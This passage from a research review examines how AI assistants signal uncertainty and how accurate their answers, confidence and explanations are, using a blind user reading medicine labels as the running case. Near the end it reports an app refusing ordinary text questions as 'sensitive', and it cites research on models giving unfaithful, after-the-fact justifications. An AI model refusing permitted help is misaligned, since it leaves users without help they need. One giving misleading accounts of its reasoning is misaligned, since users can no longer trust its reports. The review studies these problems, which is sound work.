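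Most participants never opened a link. When people opened one, they accepted 63% of Theta's wrong answers, compared with 76% when they left the links closed. People who opened links may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links in the experiment also led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which links in AI products don't always do.

Even when Theta was wrong, sources raised participants' average confidence in their own answers, from 4.92 out of 7 with nothing added to 5.43 with sources, although about two-thirds of the answers they gave with sources were wrong.

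Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. Kim and colleagues let participants write a follow-up question or say that they were satisfied. When Theta gave only a wrong answer, people wrote a question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it added an explanation. The drop was about as large when Theta was right. An app that opens with a satisfying explanation may therefore discourage people from asking for the layer that contains the warning. However, participants knew that they wouldn't see a reply, so they had little reason to write a question in either case.

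### Answers that contradict themselves or each other

Someone who can't look anything up may still notice a contradiction. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained one. In one, more than two-thirds of South America's population was said to live in Brazil, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

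The comparison uses only three questions, and people may have found those easier for other reasons. None of Theta's right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people less likely to accept right answers. Discouragingly, people accepted 70% of the answers that contradicted themselves.

An assistant can be designed to show users contradictions by answering the same question several times. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested this in *One vs. Many* by asking 252 people in Britain and the United States which European country had the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave an answer, then read one, two or three passages written by ChatGPT and edited by the researchers. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants couldn't search for the answer, and only about a fifth of people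 in a pilot study had known or guessed it.

Lee and colleagues counted how often people switched to the passages' answer after starting with a different one. When three passages disagreed, they used the majority's answer. The figures below are totals of their counts.

| | One passage, or several that agreed | Three passages, split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from the wrong answer to the right one | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
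| Switched from the right answer to the wrong one | 18 of 19 (95%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people less willing to switch to the wrong answer, but it also made them less willing to switch to the right one, by about the same amount. They became more sceptical, but there is no sign that they became better at judging which answers to trust. The groups are small, so the true figures could differ somewhat.

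Lee and colleagues are more positive because they also measured how well people answered comprehension questions, including the one about Nobel laureates. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed. After adjusting for factors such as how many passages were right, the researchers found that disagreement improved scores when people read two passages but not when they read three. Some participants said the differences had made them stop and think.

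The experiment may also understate how useful disagreement is as a signal. The researchers arranged the passages so that three matching ones were wrong as often as they were right. Real assistants are usually better than that. Suppose an assistant answers a yes-or-no question three times, is right 80% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently. When all three answers agree, they are right about 98% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 80% of the time. A user who couldn't check could then accept unanimous answers and ask for help with split ones. But an assistant often makes the same mistake repeatedly, so the real figure for unanimous answers would be lower.

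Participants also rated the AI system as less capable when its passages conflicted. Ratings like these are weak evidence about reliance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and concluded that people who report less trust don't consistently change how much they rely on a system. In one of the studies, people's trust ratings fell more than their reliance did after they saw an AI system make errors.

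### Saying "I'm not sure"

An assistant can also say that it is unsure, but how much people rely on its answer depends heavily on the wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on one that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% on one that began "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase was probably tested on only about 25 people. Even so, the range is wide enough that badly chosen phrases could lead people to reject or accept nearly everything an assistant tells them.

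Other researchers tested hedged answers in 2023 with 404 Americans, who answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI search engine that was right half the time. They could also use any other source, including the web. For one group, half the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

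| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 35% | 22% |
| AI system that never hedged | 67% | 12% |
| "I'm not sure" group, unhedged answers | 56% | 8% |
| "I'm not sure" group, hedged answers | 48% | 11% |
| "It's unclear" group, unhedged answers | 67% | 5% |
| "It's unclear" group, hedged answers | 52% | 17% |

These figures are statistical estimates from an exploratory analysis. People without the AI system never saw its answers, so their row shows how often they made the same mistakes unaided. They made those mistakes far less often than any group that had the system's help.

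Both kinds of hedge reduced over-reliance by more than they increased under-reliance, which is surprising for a hedge placed at random. The hedges probably reminded people to verify the answers, which these people could do, unlike the woman with the medicine bottle. In the "I'm not sure" group, people reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

The result also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose it were right 90% of the time and the impersonal hedge changed people's behaviour by the same amount. For every 100 hedged answers, people would accept about 1.5 fewer wrong answers and reject about 10.5 more right ones. For most questions, that would do more harm than good. An assistant that is usually right should hedge only the answers most likely to be wrong, but the models that Zhu and colleagues tested often couldn't identify them.

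Hedging doesn't always reduce trust. In one experiment, 156 people played a word-guessing game with help from an AI system that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the system was accurate. If people trust moderate hedging more even when the advice is bad, the hedging alone won't calibrate their trust.

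### Translations into a language the user can't read

Translation is the closest parallel to blindness in these experiments, because a doctor who knows no Chinese cannot read a Chinese translation of her instructions, however much time or medical knowledge she has.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested two kinds of help on 65 doctors in this position. The doctors saw 28 sentences from an American hospital's discharge instructions for emergency patients, each with a Chinese translation by Google Translate. They decided whether to give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. The researchers had deliberately picked many sentences likely to be mistranslated, and bilingual doctors judged 13 of the 28 translations inaccurate.

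All the doctors first judged the translations without help. Then 30 of them saw a quality estimate, in which another AI system rated the translation as consistent with the original, keeping most of its meaning or keeping only some of it. The other 35 saw Google Translate's back-translation into English.

The doctors who saw quality estimates made better decisions overall, on a measure that gives more weight to confident decisions. Those who saw back-translations were better at catching the most dangerous errors.

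The estimates themselves were useful but far from perfect. A doctor who gave patients only the translations that the system labelled consistent would have passed on 4 of the 13 inaccurate ones and withheld 5 of the 15 accurate ones. She would have had an appropriate reliance ratio of about 2.2 without checking anything. But the system labelled as consistent two of the nine translations that carried at least a moderate risk of harm.

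A quality estimate can miss a dangerous error because it scores the sentence as a whole. If a translation gets one digit of a dose wrong, nearly all of the sentence is still right. A back-translation shows the doctor the content, so she may see that the dose has changed, and she knows from her medical training that it matters.

Back-translation can hide errors. For example, a system might translate "Take once a day" into Spanish but leave the word "once" unchanged, and in Spanish "once" means eleven. If the system also leaves the word unchanged when translating back, the English looks perfect, but the patient reads an instruction to take eleven a day. Translating back can also introduce errors that make a good translation look bad. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on booking hotel rooms in which back-translations made people much more confident without improving the translations.

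*Should I Share this Translation?* tested four kinds of help on 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish. Each person saw 20 Spanish translations of sentences about COVID-19, half of them good enough to share with a neighbour, and judged each one first without help and then with it. The help was a back-translation, highlighted errors, a short written assessment by a language model, or a table of questions and answers. To make the table, a model wrote questions about the English original, then answered them once from the original and once from the back-translation. Matching answers appeared in orange and different ones in blue.

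The question-and-answer tables helped most, improving decisions significantly more than the highlights or the written assessments did. People also found them the least tiring, most helpful and most trustworthy. The tables probably worked well because they direct attention to facts. If the original says to isolate for ten days and the back-translation says two, a reader could easily miss the difference in a paragraph but would see it in a table.

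The highlights didn't significantly help, possibly because they marked suspected errors in the Spanish text. An English speaker could see that a Spanish word was doubtful and how serious the system rated the error, but not what the word meant. The highlights and the written assessments also led more people to change a correct decision to an incorrect one. The paper calls this over-reliance, though some of these people rejected a good translation, which would be under-reliance in Lee and See's terms.

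None of the four kinds of help made the task easy. Only 25 of the 73 people earned the bonus for getting more than 70% of their decisions right, when guessing would get about 50%. People were also better at recognising good translations than at spotting bad ones, although spotting bad ones matters more for safety.

The parallel with blindness is weaker than it first appears, because the translation runs in the opposite direction. The doctors and the neighbours could read the original messages they were sending, so they could compare a back-translation with them. The woman with the medicine bottle is more like someone who receives a letter in Spanish and gets an English translation. She can understand the assistant's answer but not the original. Translating the English back into Spanish wouldn't help the letter's recipient much, because they couldn't read either Spanish version.

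A quality estimate doesn't have this problem, since it requires no work from the reader. A question-and-answer table could also work for a blind user if it compared two separate readings of the label instead of comparing one reading with the original. The app could use each reading to answer what the drug is, how strong it is and how often to take it, then mention only the answers that differ. It would still miss any mistake that both readings shared.

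### Doubt with and without a way to check

The effect of a disclosure can depend on whether people can check the answer. In the medical experiment, people could search the web, and a hedge placed at random led them to reject more wrong answers than right ones. In the experiment about Nobel laureates, where people couldn't search, conflicting passages made them resist right and wrong answers about equally. Bo and colleagues' results for logic questions and jars of beans fit this pattern.

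These tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Researchers could test it directly by giving everyone the same hedged medical answers and letting only half of them search. If the pattern holds, vague expressions of doubt would help people who can check the answers, but would mostly make other people reject more answers, whether correct or not.

Specific information about an answer is more promising for people who can't check it. The doctors who saw quality estimates couldn't read Chinese, but they made better decisions than those who saw back-translations. The estimates helped because they were right more often than not. Users who can't check depend entirely on the accuracy of the estimates and have no way to notice if it declines.

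Lack of time can leave people who could check an answer in much the same position as people who can't. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. An extra minute matters little to someone with one question and plenty of time, but someone in a hurry may open no links and so miss evidence that an answer is wrong.

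### Layers compared with everything at once

None of these experiments gave one group an answer and its supporting information in layers and gave another group the same material all at once. They compared different kinds of information, or some information with none. The experiment with PathFinder, the device for getting out of a driverless car, came closer, but only the layered version used touch.

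Some indirect evidence suggests that the amount and timing of information matter. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) cites an experiment in which people who got more information about how a system worked became worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes. The experimenters thought the information may have overloaded people. If so, layers might help by giving people less to take in at first, but the experiment didn't test layers.

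Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment that varied when people saw an AI system's explanation. Making them wait for it was one of the techniques used to push them to think. People accepted fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 publications on attempts to match people's trust to what a system can do, and found no field studies among them.

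Kim and colleagues' materials would suit a proper test of layered disclosure. One group could see Theta's answer with the explanation and sources, while another saw only the answer and a button to show the rest. The result would probably depend on what the researchers put behind the button. People accepted 83% of wrong answers with an explanation and 78% without one, so hiding the explanation might reduce over-reliance slightly, though people would also reject more right answers. Hiding the sources could increase over-reliance, because people accepted 68% of wrong answers when they saw sources alongside the answer, and those who never pressed the button would accept 78%.

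## How accurate AI assistants' answers and warnings are

Warnings from a label-reading app help a blind woman only if they appear mostly when the app has misread a label. Researchers have measured how often AI systems are wrong and how well they signal their errors, but mostly in separate tests.

### Photographs that blind people take

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind people. A caption counted as correct only if the product, brand and variety were all right. The two best models, both from 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

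| Flaw in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 correct | Gemini correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% |
| Rotated only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% |
| Badly framed only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% |
| Blurred only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Two or more flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| All flawed photographs | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% |

GPT-4.1 failed on 1.5% of the good photographs and 25% of the flawed ones. Two models that anyone can download, Llama 3.2 and Molmo, failed on more than half of the flawed photographs.

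Some of these failures were harmless, such as when Llama left "Chewy" and "& Friends" out of the name on a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends. But Garg and colleagues excluded photographs that most sighted reviewers couldn't recognise, so blind people's photographs are, on the whole, harder to recognise than the ones they kept. They cite a study of 265 pictures of medicine packaging from the same collection, of which only 46% were legible.

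An app could simply warn users whenever a photograph is flawed. In this set, that warning would have caught 284 of GPT-4.1's 295 failures, but it would also have flagged 846 correct captions. A quarter of the flagged captions were wrong. In the invented example of the medicine labels, asking someone was worthwhile when the chance of an error was above 12.5%, so by that standard the warning would be worth acting on. The app would have to judge only the photograph, not whether its own caption was correct.

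But people sorted these photographs by hand, and apps may do it less well. Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people. On average, they rated their apps' help in spotting such flaws between "very little" and "somewhat". One said it was hard to tell whether the problem was "a lighting, placement, or angle issue". More than 45% of the respondents said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medicine label.

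### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026, but related tests suggest that bad photographs are still a problem. In *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026), blur made every model worse at naming objects in greyscale photographs, and three leading models lost as much accuracy as people did. Most people could recognise the products in Garg and colleagues' photographs, so newer models may do much better on those than GPT-4.1 did, though they probably can't read a label too blurred for anyone to read.

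Small print in a photograph can be hard for a model to read, because AI services often shrink the image before the model receives it. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, printed random codes at different sizes on blank images and measured how large the letters had to be for a model to read half the codes. On an image about as large as a 12-megapixel phone photograph, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 6.5 pixels tall and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 7.5.

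Seven pixels is small enough for a close-up of a medicine bottle. If a sharp photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 20 centimetres, seven pixels span about a third of a millimetre, which is smaller than the print on the bottle. If the photograph covers two metres of kitchen, seven pixels span 3.5 millimetres, and the dose may be unreadable.

An app can partly fix this without the user's help. Vohra and Xu also asked 601 questions about small details in large photographs. When they cut each photograph into up to nine overlapping tiles and sent them with an overview, the Claude and Gemini models' accuracy rose by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points.

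Even current models still have difficulty with medicines. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four leading models on 200 real prescriptions from Indian outpatient clinics, many of them hard to read. Every model invented some content, and all four read the table of medicines 20 to 29 points less accurately than the rest of the sheet. The most dangerous inventions came mostly from gaps in the models' knowledge of drugs, which a better photograph would not fix, rather than from misread handwriting.

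### How to test stated confidence

An assistant can give a confidence level with each answer. To test whether these levels are accurate, researchers group answers by confidence level and compare each group's level with the share of its answers that were correct. Suppose three apps each read 100 medicine labels, 80 of them correctly.

| App | Stated confidence | Labels | Read correctly | Share correct |
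|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| B | 95% | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| B | 20% | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| C | 99% | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| C | 90% | 20 | 4 | 20% |

App A claims 80% confidence for every label and gets 80% right. It is perfectly calibrated, but the woman can't tell which 20 readings need checking. App B is also calibrated, and it separates correct readings from incorrect ones. App C is badly overconfident, but it separates them as well as B does. Someone who knew C's record would treat "90%" as a serious warning.

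Researchers often summarise calibration as the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, weighted by the number of answers in each group. The gap is zero for A and B and about 17 points for C. Researchers measure separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This chance is 0.5 for A, which is no better than guessing, and 0.875 for B and C.

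The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Lower scores are better. B scores 0.07. A scores 0.16, slightly better than C's 0.17, although C would be far more useful to someone who knew how to interpret its numbers.

### How good stated confidence is

On text questions, the best models do fairly well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some deliberately impossible to answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random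 and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it is newer than several models that beat it.

A leading model can also resemble App C. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It then attempted 87 of them.

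| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 problems, far more than the 9 it solved, though solving 9 open research problems is impressive. The forecasts still helped identify the promising problems, with a separation score of 0.714. They were predictions about future work rather than confidence in a finished answer, and they provide little evidence about reading labels. As with biased weather forecasts, a record of real success rates can correct numbers that are consistently too high, but it can't make App A's identical numbers informative.

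Results with images vary greatly between models. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested two small models on foggy pictures. In thick fog, they answered 22% and 26% of one set of questions correctly, but their average stated confidence was between 73% and 99%. Their confidence also depended on how the researchers worded the request. When the researchers told one model to give a low confidence number if the image was too unclear, its average confidence rose from 90% to 96%.

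The probabilities a model gives to its own words may indicate errors better than the confidence it states. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), two small models' stated confidence about degraded photographs was no better than chance at detecting errors, while these probabilities detected errors almost perfectly. However, companies often don't let app developers see them.

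Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model answered correctly from tiles of a photograph but not from the whole photograph, where shrinking had probably erased the detail. In about half of these cases, the larger Claude and Gemini models answered that the whole image didn't show enough detail. In most of the others, the Claude models gave a wrong answer with low confidence. They gave a confident wrong answer in 5% to 9% of all these cases, compared with 43% to 48% for the Gemini models. A rule such as "check anything below 70% confidence" would therefore protect users of the Claude models much better than users of the Gemini models.

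Refusing to answer is also a kind of warning. In *JMed48k* (2026), researchers removed the pictures from Japanese medical exam questions, and GPT-5 declined to answer some of them. When they told it to guess, it got 25% of those right, close to the roughly 20% expected by chance, so its refusals were justified. This result doesn't measure how often GPT-5 answered when it should have refused.

Refusals were less helpful in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, which used a 2024 model. The app declined to answer 28 of the 156 questions about text and graphics, mostly because it classed the content as sensitive, but it gave confident-sounding answers when text was unreadable. Users therefore couldn't treat an answer as a sign that the text was legible.

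Asking a model about its general weaknesses works no better. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), models predicted how much their accuracy would fall as images became blurred, cluttered or partly hidden. Most of the models that anyone can download overestimated the effect of blur and underestimated the effect of clutter. For nearly every model, the average fall among the other models was a more accurate prediction than the model's own. An app's maker would do better to test the app on blind people's photographs and publish the results.

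### Agreement among repeated answers

An app can also estimate confidence by asking a model the same question many times. If 45 of 50 answers match, the agreement is 90%. Repeating the question catches errors that vary between attempts, but not those the model makes consistently, since all 45 matching answers can give the wrong dose.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to graduate-level science questions. Students asked GPT-4.1 each of their questions 50 times. In 77% of these tests, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement tests. On 28% of the questions, the model was consistently wrong for every student who tried them, although the students had written their own prompts.

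Models whose answers agreed more weren't necessarily more accurate, either. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's repeated answers agreed less than GPT-4.1's (82% on average, against 89%) but were right slightly more often (52%, against 48%). With every model, agreement tended to be higher for right answers, so it is a weak signal of accuracy. These questions are much harder than reading a clear label, so the share of unanimous errors would presumably be lower in a kitchen.

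Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that part of the agreement came from their order. A blind user can do the equivalent by taking a new photograph in different light.

### When different models make the same mistake

Users who check one app's answer against another's may be getting both answers from the same model. Garg and colleagues note that Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT, the most common tools in their 2025 survey, all ran on GPT-4-class models from OpenAI. Two of these apps could easily misread a label in the same way, and few users would know that both relied on OpenAI's models.

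Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

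In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote among 15 models was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 models in a large comparison failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as the overlap between pairs of models would suggest. Models that fail on the same problem can still give different wrong answers, in which case a user who compares them at least learns that something is wrong, but she is misled if the wrong answers match.

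Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are both wrong about a false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose two apps each misread 10% of labels. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of labels. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers, both would be wrong on about 3.3%.

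In the worst case, the two apps give the same wrong reading whenever they are both wrong. About 4% of the readings they agree on would then be wrong, compared with 10% for one app alone and 1% if their errors were independent. Comparing apps therefore helps, but much less than a user might assume. When the apps disagree, which would happen on about one label in seven, she should ask somebody.

Choosing apps from different companies may help less than choosing accurate ones. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families instead of the same family, the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, that share rose slightly. Both methods used the models' internal activity rather than their written answers, so the figures for apps could differ.

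Someone who can't see the label can catch some of the errors that two models share by checking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. For models' written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the test. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so there was no contradiction to find. A blind user could ask whether the label says 200 milligrams and, in a new chat, whether it says something else.

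### Whether explanations reflect how a model reached its answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. This is hard to observe directly, so they look for inconsistencies. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes some signs of unfaithfulness, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and constructing a different justification each time, or changing its answer because of a hint in the question and arguing for the new one. Other researchers insert a mistake into a model's written reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably had little effect on it.

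Models that reason at length before answering do better on such tests but are still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A model can also appear faithful while leaving out an important factor, and users have trouble noticing the omission.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides the most encouraging evidence. AI models predicted another model's behavior more accurately when they were given its explanations, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations therefore contain information about how a model decides, though most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), however, argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models'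 explanations of their own behavior.

An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. An app might misread the first digit of a dose and truthfully report that it took "200 milligrams" from the line under the drug's name. Faithfulness would matter more if the app had guessed the dose from general information about the drug, as the prescription models seem to have done with some medicines, because the woman would want to know that the app had not read the number from her bottle.

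### Which layers have known accuracy

The answer is the only layer that has been measured well on blind people's own photographs, and only in models from 2024 and 2025. Researchers have tested models' stated confidence thoroughly on text questions and have begun to test it on degraded images. The results differ so much between models that a developer can't assume a new model's stated confidence is as accurate as its predecessor's.

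The accuracy of the reasons assistants give is less well measured, partly because there are two kinds of reason. Some describe how the model reached its answer, which is hard to establish, and tests give only indirect evidence of it. Others describe the photograph, such as a statement that glare covers the first digit on a label. Sighted people could check a thousand of these statements and count the false ones, which would be the more useful measurement for a user who can't see the label.

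Researchers can also test sources by opening each linked page and checking whether it supports the answer. But for the dose on a particular bottle, the natural source is the label. A pharmacy's electronic tag would be a better second layer than a link back to a photograph of the label.
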